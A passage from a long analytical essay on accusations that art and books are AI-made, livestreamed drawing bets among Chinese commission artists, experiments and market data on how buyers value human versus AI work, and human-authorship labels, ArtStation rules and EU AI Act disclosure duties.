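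The novel dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award, over the AI allegations and claims of plagiarism. Orélien then gave up collecting evidence that he had written the book, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026), published by a company that sells AI writing software. A month later his German publisher cancelled its edition, citing undisclosed AI use (Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026)). None of these reports describes evidence that would settle whether he wrote it.

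Other accusations have turned out to be wrong. In August 2023 people accused the Japanese manga illustrator Rui Araizumi of selling AI pictures at Comiket, a large comics fair in Tokyo. Automaton's *Famous Japanese illustrator accused of using AI generated art* (2023) explains that Araizumi had posted illustrations in a very different style from usual. Araizumi responded with videos of the drawing process and screenshots of the files showing each picture's separate layers.

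Fans of Dungeons & Dragons made the same mistake about promotional art by Katerina Ladon, who told them, "This witch hunt is making me sick" (Creative Bloq's *This artist shouldn't have to prove that her Dungeons and Dragons art*). A detection site wrongly classified work by another artist, Johanna Tarkela, as machine-made. Willison (2024) quotes her plea that people compare a picture with the artist's portfolio before accusing anyone. This is sensible advice, but it would not have helped Araizumi, whose portfolio had prompted the suspicion.

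Once people believe an accusation that a picture is AI-made, they can find faults to support it. In May 2026 an X user posted a real Monet painting of waterlilies, claimed to have generated it, and asked people to explain what made it inferior to a real Monet. Creative Bloq's *How an 'AI' Monet painting fooled 7M people* (2026) treats the response as a warning about false accusations. The seven million figure counts views rather than people fooled, and the user lied about the painting's origin instead of asking people to guess it. Still, the stunt shows that quality does little to protect a picture after somebody has called it AI.

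Even people who guess correctly can be misinformed. In *Milan Art Institute's Epic AI Error* (2024), the painter Gwenn Seemel describes a video in which judges had to tell AI art from human art. All of them correctly said that a person had made Seemel's painting of a waterfall, but the people running the game told them they were wrong.

### Showing the work

Artists accused of using AI usually respond by showing how they made the picture. Some prepare in advance, like the sculptor who told Jiang and colleagues about recording the making of most pieces. Artists then have to use the recording to persuade people who already suspect them of lying, and this is getting harder.

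A commission artist in Shen and colleagues' study said that accused artists used to publish the drawing process for the disputed picture, but AI can now fake this too. Genuine recordings can also raise suspicion. One accuser distrusted a video because the artist had made almost no changes at the drafting stage, and another because it began with line work and had no draft. An artist who draws confidently straight onto the canvas may therefore be suspected of using AI.

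Writers have less evidence to show, because a typed draft looks the same whoever composed it. In July 2026 Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in chemistry, lost a two-book deal reportedly worth $2.4 million when his agents withdrew his crime novel. *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), a post on the technology blog SmarterArticles, lists the evidence he offered, including time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book. The agents replied that they could no longer substantiate what he had told them and indicated that his account had changed in some respects. It is unclear whether they found the drafts unpersuasive or gave more weight to the changes in his account.

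Several companies now sell writers software that records typing, saves every revision and timestamps the file. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told WIRED that a cheat can type out AI text by hand or run a program that types it automatically. Spero sells a rival kind of evidence, but he is right that this is possible, so a keystroke log can't prove that a person composed the text. Honest writers may also leave poor records because they switch between documents or dictate notes into a phone.

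Recording also costs time, and its worth depends on how many copies the artist sells. Take the buyer who would pay £40 for a hand-drawn print and £15 for a generated one, and who offers £30 because of a 40% chance that the illustrator is lying. If a film of the drawing cuts that chance to 10%, the offer rises to

0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 15 = £37.50.

The film is worth £7.50 a print. If it takes five hours to shoot and edit, and the illustrator values an hour at £15, it costs £75 and pays for itself after ten sales. A commission sells only once, so the same film would lose £67.50. Artists who work on commission are therefore the least able to afford a film, although they have the most need to reassure a particular client.

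### Drawing for a wager

Chinese commission artists sometimes prove that their work is their own by drawing on a livestream. Their clients pay them to draw characters, often ones the clients invented, in the style of Japanese anime. The clients could get such pictures from an AI generator, so they are paying largely for the artist's labour and attention, and an artist who secretly uses AI has cheated them. Clients or onlookers who suspect this may challenge the artist to an *AI duidu*, a bet that the artist must settle by drawing live.

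Shen and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had taken part as accusers, accused artists or intermediaries. A bet usually runs as follows:

1. Somebody notices signs of AI in a picture, such as an extra finger, a necklace that stops halfway or a style unlike the artist's earlier work, and says so in public. Either side can then propose a bet, and accused artists often do.
2. The two sides agree on terms and choose an intermediary to hold the money. Each typically stakes two or three times the artist's price for a commission, though some play for a public apology.
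3. The artist draws a new picture on a livestream. The accuser often chooses a subject that resembles the disputed picture and reveals it only after the stream has started, which leaves no time to prepare an AI version. A second camera sometimes films the artist's hands and desk.
4. Recognised artists and experienced clients compare the new drawing with the disputed picture and vote on whether the artist used AI. The intermediary announces the result and pays the winner.

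According to one interviewee, the bets at first involved no money, and people just asked a suspected artist to draw live. Stakes came later, to stop artists from running off and to compensate those wrongly accused. In one bet, each side put up 800 yuan, and 252 of the 287 voters decided that the artist had used AI.

Watching artists draw is a better test than staring at the finished picture. It catches people who can't draw, and one interviewee thought ten minutes of sketching was enough in obvious cases. It is much worse at judging people who can draw, because voters see only their current skill and have to infer how they made the picture weeks ago. A skilled artist who used AI to save time can pass, and an honest artist can fail by drawing badly that evening.

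Cheats who don't draw well can also beat the test by hiring a better artist to draw in their place or by keeping a reference picture off camera. Shen and colleagues also heard of intermediaries who took bribes, and one who vanished with the stakes.

The conditions are hard on honest artists too. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked the early stages. The artist thought the result only "somewhat unsatisfactory". Another bet limited bathroom breaks to five minutes. Some artists avoided correcting lines for fear of looking suspicious, so filming changed the process it was supposed to show.

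The results can't show how often the voters are right. The 17 interviewees listed 20 bets, perhaps counting some twice. Accusers won ten, eight collapsed before a verdict, two were still open, and artists won none. One interviewee estimated that only ten or twenty artists had ever cleared their names. Another thought this was because people rarely challenge artists whose work looks normal, which would mean that most of the accused were guilty. But biased voters would produce the same results, and nobody has an independent record of who used AI. Shen and colleagues also warn that they spoke to many more accusers and intermediaries than to accused artists.

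An honest artist with these odds has good reason to refuse. With 800 yuan on each side, an artist who expects a 30% chance of winning over the voters can expect to lose

0.7 × 800 − 0.3 × 800 = 320 yuan,

and also risks a place on a public blacklist. Accepting makes financial sense only with a better than even chance. Yet interviewees said that people often read a refusal or a withdrawal as a confession, even though, as one accuser pointed out, plenty of artists are socially anxious.

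Accusers also face some pressure, because others may call them slanderers if they won't bet money on their claim. That probably discourages some careless accusations. Most interviewees thought the bets were worth having despite their faults, mainly because they deter people from secretly using AI. They may be right, but the bets also harm some honest artists. One accused artist reported the online abuse that followed to the police, who opened a case.

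### The pressure to stay the same

Accusers often treat a change of style as evidence. It led people to suspect Araizumi, and five of Shen and colleagues' interviewees named inconsistency with an artist's earlier work as a sign of AI. One of Dibia's reviewers suspected *Martha Stewart's Gardening Handbook* of being AI-written because it "doesn't read like her at all". A change of style is some evidence, since some people's style changes because they have started using a generator. But artists also change style because they are learning, are bored, or have a client who wants something different.

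Shen and colleagues conclude that artists may feel they have to keep a consistent style instead of trying new directions. This is a plausible inference from how accusers behave, but nobody has yet measured whether artists experiment less. If they do, suspicion will have reduced human creativity, and surveys of audiences would not detect the loss because audiences see only the work that gets made.

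Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, say that new artists and writers run a higher risk of being accused of using AI because there is no established style to compare their work with. They also say that accusations have fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors, but they base this on press reports, which can't show how common accusations are in each group. They also cite research in which software for detecting AI text was biased against people writing in a second language.

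Good technique can also make readers suspect AI. In Alexander's test, 477 readers said their main strategy was to judge technically impressive art as AI. When readers explained a verdict by calling a picture too perfect, too clean or too smooth, they had judged it to be AI 72% of the time. Readers were also more likely to attribute pictures they didn't love to AI, so an illustrator can attract suspicion for drawing too well or not well enough.

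Conventional work also attracts suspicion. The novelist Vanessa Riley complains that people have accused books of being AI-generated for having familiar plots and settings, which readers of romance and fantasy expect (Riley). In Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), on allegations against entries for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, Tori Egherman points out that AI models learned those conventions from human writers, and wonders how a system trained on good human writing can judge whether a person wrote something.

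An artist can lose work over suspected AI use, even if nobody proves it. Mohr (2026), in *AI Witch Hunts*, describes an author who loved a new book cover but felt unable to use it because so many commenters thought it was AI-generated, although the designer had said it wasn't. The author worried that readers who distrusted the cover would assume AI had written the book too.

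## What people pay for and look at

The author who gave up a book cover because commenters took it for AI work was guessing how readers would behave. Surveys seem to support such guesses, because many people say they value human work more. For creative work, though, these stated preferences often differ from what economists call revealed preferences, which are what people actually choose, pay for or spend time on. In experiments with money at stake, an AI label has sometimes lowered what people pay and sometimes made no detectable difference. On at least two large websites, human makers have lost sales and attention to AI work.

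### Saying and paying

Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Struggle Premium*, asked 70 people whether they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work, and 51 (72.9%) said yes. The researchers, from universities in Bangladesh, chose people who regularly look at digital creative work. About 71% were students, 73% were men, and more than half were between 25 and 34.

The "struggle premium" of the title is the extra value people attach to a work because of the human effort they see in it. But the question had only yes or no as answers and didn't mention a price, so a "yes" could mean ten pence or a hundred pounds. The same part of the questionnaire included questions on whether AI art lacks emotional depth and makes originality harder to value, which may have encouraged people to answer "yes".

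The researchers probably understate another of their results. They asked people to choose between human work with visible effort and AI work without it, on a five-point scale from "definitely human" to "definitely AI", and treated the low average of 1.73 as a sign of weak preference. If 1 meant "definitely human", as the order suggests, people strongly preferred the human work, though this was only a stated preference.

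For *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), Abel and Johnson had 654 Americans read the first part of a short story in December 2024. GPT-4 had written the story, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the readers believed that Brown had written it, and the others learned that ChatGPT had. The story broke off as the professor began to answer a student's email. Readers then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text to read it.

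To get honest answers, the researchers asked people for the most they would pay to read the ending, and then a computer drew a price at random. Anyone whose limit was at or above that price paid it and read the ending. A reader who values the ending at 20 cents does best to name 20, because naming 30 risks paying 25 for it and naming 10 risks missing it at a price of 15.

Readers rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower when they thought ChatGPT had written it. But the average offers in the two groups were about 18 cents and differed by only 0.2 cents, and the time people were willing to work differed by a few seconds. The researchers also secretly timed how long people spent reading and found a difference of about 2%, which could be due to chance.

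Afterwards, 36.6% of the readers said they would pay more for human writing, half the share in the survey by Sultana and colleagues. Most of this group said that human writing is more meaningful, and 64% said they cared about writers' livelihoods. They rated the story half a standard deviation lower when it carried the AI label, but offered about as much money for the ending with the label as without it.

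That is a striking mismatch, though the experiment is less decisive than it looks. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more on average. If better ratings cause higher offers at that rate, the label should have lowered offers by

0.28 × 4.8 = 1.3 cents.

The published significance level implies a standard error of about 1.1 cents for the difference in offers, so the experiment would usually miss a drop of that size. A drop of much more than 2.4 cents, or about 13%, is unlikely, however. The label may therefore have reduced payment a little, in line with the ratings, but probably not by much.

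The point at which readers made their offers also helped the AI story. Someone halfway through a story wants to know what happens and may pay for the ending whoever wrote it. A shopper choosing between two unopened novels has no such reason to overlook the label. The readers' offers were also private, while someone who buys a handmade print at a market may be paying partly to be seen supporting an artist.

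### Prints, songs and advertisements

In *Valuing AI Art* (2024), Lane, Pickard and Walker planned laboratory auctions of art prints, using human and AI pictures that people could not reliably tell apart. They gave their conclusion in the title of the resulting 2025 paper, *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*. Hamburg University of Technology's *A Silver Lining?* (2026) announces a further paper by the three and Timo Heinrich, with a title that turns this conclusion into a question.

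*Valuing AI Art* (2026) is the team's plan for a larger round of auctions with members of the British public. Each person gets £12 and bids on ten items, which are either small art prints or mugs with a haiku on them. Each person sees only human-made items or only AI-made ones, and knows which. Bidders compete in groups of four, and only one of the ten rounds, chosen at random, counts. The highest bidder wins the item but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding less than an item is worth to you can lose you the item but can't lower the price you pay.

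The team predicted lower bids for AI items of both kinds, and planned for 252 people in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. Bids in the earlier laboratory auctions had a standard deviation of 2.33, so if that figure is in pounds, the smallest gap the experiment can reliably detect is

0.25 × 2.33 = £0.58.

The study would probably not detect a premium of 20p. It also leaves out the side-by-side comparison that raised ratings of human work in earlier experiments, so shoppers who see both kinds of print together might still pay more for the human-drawn one.

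Research on music offers clearer evidence that disclosing AI use can reduce what people will pay. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement ran two experiments in 2024. In one, telling some listeners that electronic dance songs were AI-generated did not lower ratings of the songs or of whole playlists, with or without vocals. In the other, people heard human-made and AI-generated pop and electronic songs, but the researchers told only some of them which was which. The listeners preferred the AI songs, but those who knew that a song was AI-generated were less keen to hear it again and less willing to pay to listen. This was mainly true of pop listeners.

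The experiments suggest that the human premium, the extra value people place on a work because they believe a person made it, varies by genre. Perhaps pop listeners care more about the singer, while fans of electronic music have long been used to sounds that nobody played by hand, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

Musicians can lose income even if listeners like them as much as ever, because of how streaming services pay. Friedrichsen and colleagues explain that the services pass on about 70% of their revenue to artists and labels according to their share of streams, so a million songs with one stream each earn as much as one song with a million. Suppose a service has £1 million to share out for 500 million streams in a month, and a singer has 1 million of them. The singer's songs earn £2,000. If AI songs then add 125 million streams without bringing in any new subscribers,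 the same singer's songs earn

£1,000,000 × 1 / 625 = £1,600.

People listen to the singer as much as before, but a fifth of the money has gone. Economists call this kind of loss crowding out. The term covers the sales, attention or output that human makers lose when AI-generated work enters their market.

The largest reported effect of disclosure is on advertising. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) summarises experiments by Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose. Advertisements that AI had made from scratch got up to 19% more clicks than those by human experts, but telling people that AI had made an advertisement cut the share who clicked by 31.5%. If both figures apply to the same advertisement, and a human-made one gets 100 clicks, the AI version gets 119 when nobody mentions AI and

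119 × 0.685 ≈ 82

when somebody does. Disclosure would more than cancel the advantage.

Clicking on an advertisement is free, and it shows interest in the product more than admiration for the picture. A buyer who learns that AI made the picture of a handbag may wonder whether the real bag looks like that. The Decoder reports that people in these experiments found AI-modified advertisements less realistic and were less inclined to buy as a result. The drop in clicks may therefore reflect distrust of the seller more than esteem for human designers, and there is no good reason to expect the same drop for a gannet print, where the picture is the product.

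### A stock image site before and after AI

Experiments can isolate the effect of a label, but their participants spend a few cents or pounds that the researchers gave them. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied real customers on one of the largest stock image sites, where businesses, bloggers and journalists buy ready-made pictures. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI-generated images, and the policy took effect about six months later. Sellers had to label any image they made even partly with AI, and risked suspension if they lied.

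The site charges the same for every image. Customers buy a monthly subscription that covers a set number of images, and sellers get 33% of the price. If a $30 plan covers ten images, the seller earns about $1 for each.

Sales on the site could have changed for many reasons in those months, such as a weak advertising market. Goldberg and Lam therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group that the policy did not affect:

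1. They sorted about 1,840 search terms into two groups. The site allowed AI images for ordinary terms such as "tennis ball", but banned them for 395 brand names such as Starbucks because of copyright concerns.
2. For each group, they measured how many newly uploaded images found a buyer before and after the policy.
3. They used the change for brand names as an estimate of what would have happened to the ordinary terms without AI, and subtracted it from the change for the ordinary terms.

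In an example with figures invented to match the published result, monthly sales for "tennis ball" rise from 100 images to 125, while sales for "Starbucks" fall from 100 to 85. Without AI, sales for "tennis ball" would presumably have fallen to 85 too, so the rise due to AI is 47% (125 / 85 = 1.47). A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute only a 25% rise to AI.

Goldberg and Lam did the subtraction in natural logarithms, which turn ratios into differences:

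ln(125 / 100) − ln(85 / 100) = 0.223 + 0.163 = 0.386.

Their actual estimate for total sales was 0.390, and they describe it as a 39% increase. For differences this large, though, a logarithm is no longer close to a percentage. Converted properly, 0.390 is a rise of about 48%, since e^0.39 = 1.48. (The conversion is approximate, because the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms.)

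| Monthly outcome once the site accepted AI images | Estimated difference in logarithms | Approximate percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| New images, all | +0.786 | +119% |
| New images made without AI | −0.217 | −20% |
| Active sellers, all | +0.636 | +89% |
| Active sellers of images made without AI | −0.247 | −22% |
| New images sold, all | +0.390 | +48% |
| New images sold, made without AI | −0.379 | −32% |

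The site sold more images than it otherwise would have, but human makers sold fewer, partly because they uploaded fewer. Their uploads fell by 20% and their sales by 32%, so each new human-made image also had about a 15% smaller chance of selling (0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85). Buyers were evidently choosing AI images over human ones. In small niche markets, AI images took over almost completely.

The number of active sellers not using AI had already fallen by about 16% in the six months between the policy's announcement and its start. Those who left may have expected to lose to AI competition, or objected to the policy on principle. Most of the decline can't be a response to buyers choosing labelled AI images, because hardly any were available then.

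The method also depends on ordinary terms and brand names following the same trend without AI. They did so before the policy, but the two markets are quite different, since 82% of new images for brand names had sold, against 24% for ordinary terms. The comparison would also mislead if photographers switched from ordinary terms to brand names, because that would raise the number of human images for brand names and make the loss for ordinary terms look too large. Goldberg and Lam tried other ways of matching the two groups and got similar results.

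In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), Goldberg says that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave." The evidence for this is thin. The researchers measured quality with software that predicts from an image's appearance whether it will sell. The average score for new images made without AI rose by about 0.12 points from a mean of 49.3, or a quarter of one percent.

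AI images cost customers as much as human ones, and the site labelled them and let customers filter them out. Customers who bought them weren't saving money or being fooled, so they must have found them at least as suitable. But the fixed price hides any premium customers would have paid for human work, because someone willing to pay double for a real photograph had no way to do so.

It also matters what these customers wanted. A journalist who needs a picture of a woman filling up her car for an article about petrol prices wants one that fits the article. The journalist might choose an AI picture at work and visit a photography exhibition at the weekend, without either kind of picture coming to mean more or less to them.

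### A market where AI sells badly

AI-generated work has had much less success on CGTrader, an online marketplace for 3D models. *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that one in six models uploaded to the site is AI-generated, but these models made up only 2.6% of sales and $1 in every $90 of revenue between June 2025 and May 2026.

On CGTrader, where prices vary, AI-made models accounted for 2.6% of sales but 1.1% of revenue, so an average AI sale earned roughly 42% as much as an average human one. Buyers weren't necessarily paying extra for human work, since the AI models may have been simpler or worse. Among CGTrader's customers, 20% had tried an AI model and found it inadequate, and only 5% had tried one that worked well. The company's chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, said that buyers want high quality and so tend to prefer human-made models, "at least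 at this point".

Comparing uploads with sales also probably understates AI's popularity. CGTrader began accepting AI-generated models only about a year before the report, so most of its more than two million models are older and human-made. Well under one in six of the models customers could buy must have been AI-generated.

The results from the two marketplaces are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Stock image customers bought AI pictures that suited them, and game designers and architects avoided AI-generated 3D models that didn't work. If those models improve, CGTrader's figures could come to resemble the stock image site's. An illustrator would learn little from either set of figures about how much the public admires drawing.

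### Fewer bookmarks on Pixiv

Pixiv, the Japanese site where illustrators posted less after AI images arrived, is free to browse. Artists there earn money by selling subscriptions, taking paid requests or selling printed books, all of which start with people noticing their work. Kim and colleagues therefore measured attention by counting bookmarks, which users add to save pictures to their collections.

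Their comparison starts on 3 October 2022, when the American company Anlatan launched NovelAI, an image generator that was unusually good at anime. It could draw a striking single picture but couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next, so it was much less useful for comics. In the following month, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were made with AI, but only 4% of new comics were. The researchers could therefore use comic artists as the comparison group, as Goldberg and Lam used brand names. Under 0.5% of the established artists switched to posting mainly AI work.

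After the launch, illustrators uploaded 10.1% fewer works a month than they would have if they had followed the same trend as comic artists. Each illustration also got 28.5% to 32.4% fewer new bookmarks a month. Bookmarks fell most for subjects with the largest influx of AI pictures, which is some evidence that competition from AI caused the drop.

The 1% of illustrators who had posted most, about 12 or more works a month, cut their uploads by around 15%, while the less active half posted about 7% more. The researchers speculate that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches or details. Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee also found that AI made some artists more productive and may have led to better evaluations from their peers, according to Boston University's *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2025).

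Illustrators who used Pixiv to sell things cut their uploads by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for other illustrators. Part of that difference comes from the comparison group of comic artists, in which those who sold things increased their uploads by about 12% relative to the others in the same months. Tokyo held its first summer comics fair since the pandemic that August (2022), so sales of printed comics may have been recovering anyway.

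In the first few months after a picture went up, human illustrations gained about 75 bookmarks a month and AI ones about 63, so the fall in bookmarks doesn't mean that viewers came to prefer AI pictures. The AI pictures in this comparison came from established artists, who already had followers, so newcomers' pictures may have done worse. But newcomers posted far more, with AI users posting about 15 illustrations a month while established illustrators posted 1.6. Viewers have limited time, so an illustrator whose work they like slightly better can still lose attention to ten times as many pictures.

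The size of the loss is uncertain because bookmarks for illustrations had already dipped relative to those for comics in the two months before the launch. Some viewers may also have tired of AI illustrations and turned to comics, the comparison group. The estimate would then count them twice, as a loss for illustrators and as a gain for comics. The data also end in March 2023, and newer generators are much better at keeping a character consistent, so comic artists have probably lost some of their protection from AI competition.

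### What artists earn

Artists can lose sales or attention on one site without losing their living. Almost half of the British illustrators surveyed by their trade association said they had lost work to AI, and The Decoder reports that about one in ten Japanese creatives say they have lost income to it. National statistics on pay and jobs are less alarming.

Makridis compared artistic occupations by exposure to AI, the share of their tasks that a large language model could plausibly do or help with. Composers and music directors score about 0.70, animators and special effects artists 0.54, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04. If AI were sharply reducing artists' incomes, composers' pay should have fallen relative to dancers' after 2022.

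At least up to 2024, pay in the artistic occupations more exposed to AI moved much as it did in the less exposed ones, according to figures that employers report to the government. The employment picture was less clear, with somewhat weaker growth in some exposed occupations in 2023. In Census Bureau data, which cover freelancers better, artists in exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, but this advantage partly faded the next year. The clearest change was that they worked longer hours from 2022 onwards.

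Working longer hours for little extra pay can lower an artist's hourly wage. An illustrator who earns £30,000 for 1,800 hours of work makes £16.67 an hour. If the same income takes 1,900 hours, the rate falls by about 5%, to £15.79. The Chinese illustrator who was drawing three or four pictures a day for roughly the old weekly fee was in a similar position. Writing for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that artists may be working more intensively because AI lets them try more versions, and that the gains may come later, if at all.

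There is good evidence against a general collapse in artists' pay, but the evidence on illustrators is weak. The exposure scores measure what language models can do, while illustrators compete with image generators. An occupation with a low score could therefore still lose work to Midjourney. The method also compares artists with one another, so it would miss a fall that hit all of them equally. Illustrators who leave the profession drop out of the data on artists' pay, which can make the profession look healthier than it is.

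Makridis cautions against taking the findings as reassurance that there is no risk of displacement. Firms can stop commissioning freelancers long before they change salaries, so any damage would probably appear first in jobs and contracts.

Steady earnings are consistent with the losses on the stock image site. A photographer who sold 200 images a month there at $1 each and lost 32% of those sales would earn $64 less a month. That could lead the photographer to stop uploading, but it would hardly show up in national earnings data. Most artists also earn money from several sources, many of which, such as teaching, weddings and live performance, are hard to replace with software.

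### Collectors and clients

Stock image customers are happy with any picture that does the job, while a collector usually wants a work by a particular artist and is paying largely for the maker's identity. Auction prices are therefore a closer measure of appreciation than stock image sales, but they have other problems.

Columbia Business School reports that a portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing by Ai-Da, a robot that its makers present as an artist, sold at auction for $1.08 million in November 2024. In early 2025 Christie's held *Augmented Intelligence*, a sale of AI art, although thousands of people had asked it to cancel. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) reports that the sale made $728,784 in total and that a work by Refik Anadol fetched the highest price. The total was less than the price of the Turing portrait.

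An auction price depends on the two highest bidders, so one record price is weak evidence of what most collectors think. The Turing portrait also came with an unusual story and heavy publicity. Anadol had exhibited in major museums before the Christie's sale, and buyers may have paid for his name much as they would for a painter's. These sales show that some collectors will pay well for AI work by a maker they have heard of, but not what the same picture would have fetched if Anadol had painted it by hand, or whether the money would otherwise have gone to a painter.

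Gallery sales might be better evidence, since galleries sell more works to more buyers, but they rarely publish what they sold or for how much. Commissions are more informative in one respect, because the client chooses a particular person to do the work when a generator could make something similar for almost nothing. The Chinese clients who bet money that an anime artist had secretly used AI care about more than how a picture looks.

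These clients are a small group of enthusiasts, though. The clients who stopped caring are hard to count because someone like a cafe owner who now makes posters with an AI image generator doesn't appear in any auction record or sales total.

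## Labels and certificates for human-made work

Few buyers will ask an artist to prove that a picture is genuine by drawing on camera for four hours, so organisations have tried two simpler methods. Some require people who use generative AI to label the result, and others let people who don't use it certify their work as human-made. An AI label usually lowers people's opinion of the work, which gives artists a reason to hide their use of AI. Because a certificate benefits whoever applies for it, the main difficulty is preventing people from falsely certifying work they made with AI.

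### The "Human Authored" mark

Since January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has let authors put a "Human Authored" logo on their books. A book qualifies if people wrote its text and AI contributed no more than a very small amount, according to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*. Authors may use a spelling or grammar checker that suggests changes to single words, but may not have AI rewrite whole sentences. They may also use AI to compile an index or think of a title.

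The rules on ideas are vaguer. The Guild accepts AI for brainstorming "only at a very high level", and says that developing characters or plot with AI goes against the spirit of the mark even if the book contains none of the AI's wording. But its definition of "Human Authored" covers only the text. A novelist who took the whole plot from a chatbot and then wrote every sentence alone would meet the definition but go against the spirit of the mark, and it's unclear whether the Guild could do anything about it.

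Authors sign an agreement stating that the claim is true. The Guild doesn't read the books to check, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. It verifies each author's identity, limits how many new titles they can register in a year, and charges non-members $10 a title. It gives each book a number, and readers can look the title up in a public database. Anyone who uses the mark falsely may have to pay damages for infringing the Guild's trademark and breaking the licence.

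The Guild rejects the complaint that this is only an honour system. It points out that authors already promise their publishers that a book is their own work, and that publishers rely on this without checking. But Hachette presumably had such a promise from Mia Ballard, and it dropped *Shy Girl* only after readers and a newspaper raised concerns. A contract makes lying riskier but no easier to detect. To win a disputed case, the Guild would also have to show that AI wrote the text, and it says no test can reliably do that.

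High damages can partly make up for this. If an author expects a false mark to bring in an extra $2,000 and would have to pay $50,000 if caught, lying loses money on average when the chance of getting caught is above 4%. The Guild may catch more than 4% of cheats, since they sometimes leave a chatbot's reply in the text or confide in somebody who later falls out with them.

### ArtStation's rules

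ArtStation is a website where many video game artists keep their portfolios. In January 2023 it let sellers tag their products "CreatedWithAI" so that buyers could hide them (ArtStation, *AI Filters*, 2023). This did not satisfy its users. Plunkett recalls in *ArtStation Has New Owners* (2026) that artists protested in large numbers over the site's failure to deal with a flood of AI images. In August 2026 its owner, Epic Games, sold it to KitBash, a company that runs platforms for 3D art.

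The new owner's first changes, in September, were mostly about AI training. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* explains that artists could already add a "NoAI" tag, which tells AI companies not to train on a picture. ArtStation now applies the tag to all work, old and new, unless the artist removes it. It is also working with the internet company Cloudflare to block the programs that AI companies use to collect pictures. Plunkett found that artists' reactions mostly fell between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late", since companies had already had years to copy the site.

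The NoAI tag doesn't tell viewers who made a picture. ArtStation still relied on the CreatedWithAI tag for that, and admitted that its label and filters had not kept generated images from swamping the site. The September rules still allowed people to post AI art, so artists asked why ArtStation didn't ban it. Foley (2026), in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art*, calls this the one question that ArtStation doesn't want to answer.

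Some evidence suggests that artists respond well to bans on AI art. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* examines two Chinese art platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it prohibited AI-generated art. The study measured what creators did, so it can't show whether viewers were happier or how much AI work people kept posting in secret.

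Somebody also has to enforce a ban. The Vault market in Belfast has about 80 stalls, and an organiser can walk round them in an afternoon. On a site the size of ArtStation, a ban would remove only the work of people who admit to using AI.

In November ArtStation chose stricter labelling instead. Creative Bloq's *Is ArtStation's new AI art policy good enough?* reports that anyone who posts a picture must now declare it as mainly generative AI, a mixture, or entirely made without generative AI. By default, the site hides work that its maker has declared as AI-generated. Users can also report pictures they suspect and choose how many reports it takes to hide a picture from them. Under the "Strict" setting, a few are enough.

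Relying on reports is risky because viewers are poor at guessing whether a picture was made with AI. If 1,000 people look at a hand-drawn picture of a gannet and 1% wrongly report it, it gets ten reports, which sounds like more than "just a few". Unless ArtStation adjusts for the number of views, an honest artist's most popular pictures will be the most likely to disappear.

ArtStation required sellers on its Marketplace to tag products that contained generative AI, but it will stop taking orders there on 18 December and move sales of digital products to another company, Gumroad (ArtStation, 2026).

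### What EU law requires

The European Union now requires some labelling under Article 50 of its AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems that were already on the market have a grace period until 2 December, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Companies that provide generators must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Those who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

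Some news reports made the law sound broader than this. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Made by AI?* (2026) said that when someone has used AI to create an image or text, "there must be a label saying so". But the Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear to be genuine. A stylised AI-generated gannet on a cafe wall probably isn't a deepfake, so the owner needn't label it. The generator's own mark is meant for software, and customers won't see it. *Shy Girl* would not have needed a label either, however much of it AI wrote, because a horror novel doesn't inform the public on matters of public interest.

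The duty is lighter still for deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. The maker only has to disclose that the work contains AI content, and may do so in a way that doesn't spoil people's enjoyment. *Galatea* hung in Belfast, outside the EU, but a gallery showing it in Dublin could probably have met this duty with a sentence on the wall.

National authorities enforce these rules, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, the Commission and the EU's AI Board have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. The rules and the code may help people who want to know whether a politician really said something, but they do very little for a shopper who wants to know who drew a picture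 of a seabird.

### Why hiding can pay

ArtStation's rules and the Guild's mark both depend largely on people telling the truth about AI, and people who tell the truth about using it usually lose by it. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a mathematical model of this problem for platforms such as YouTube. In a simplified version, an illustrator has an AI-generated picture that viewers would value at 10 if they thought a person had made it. The illustrator can expect one of three results:

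- If the illustrator discloses the AI, viewers value the picture at 60% of its quality, which is 6.
- If the illustrator hides it and the platform finds out, viewers halve that again, to 3.
- If the illustrator hides it and nobody finds out, the picture keeps its full value of 10.

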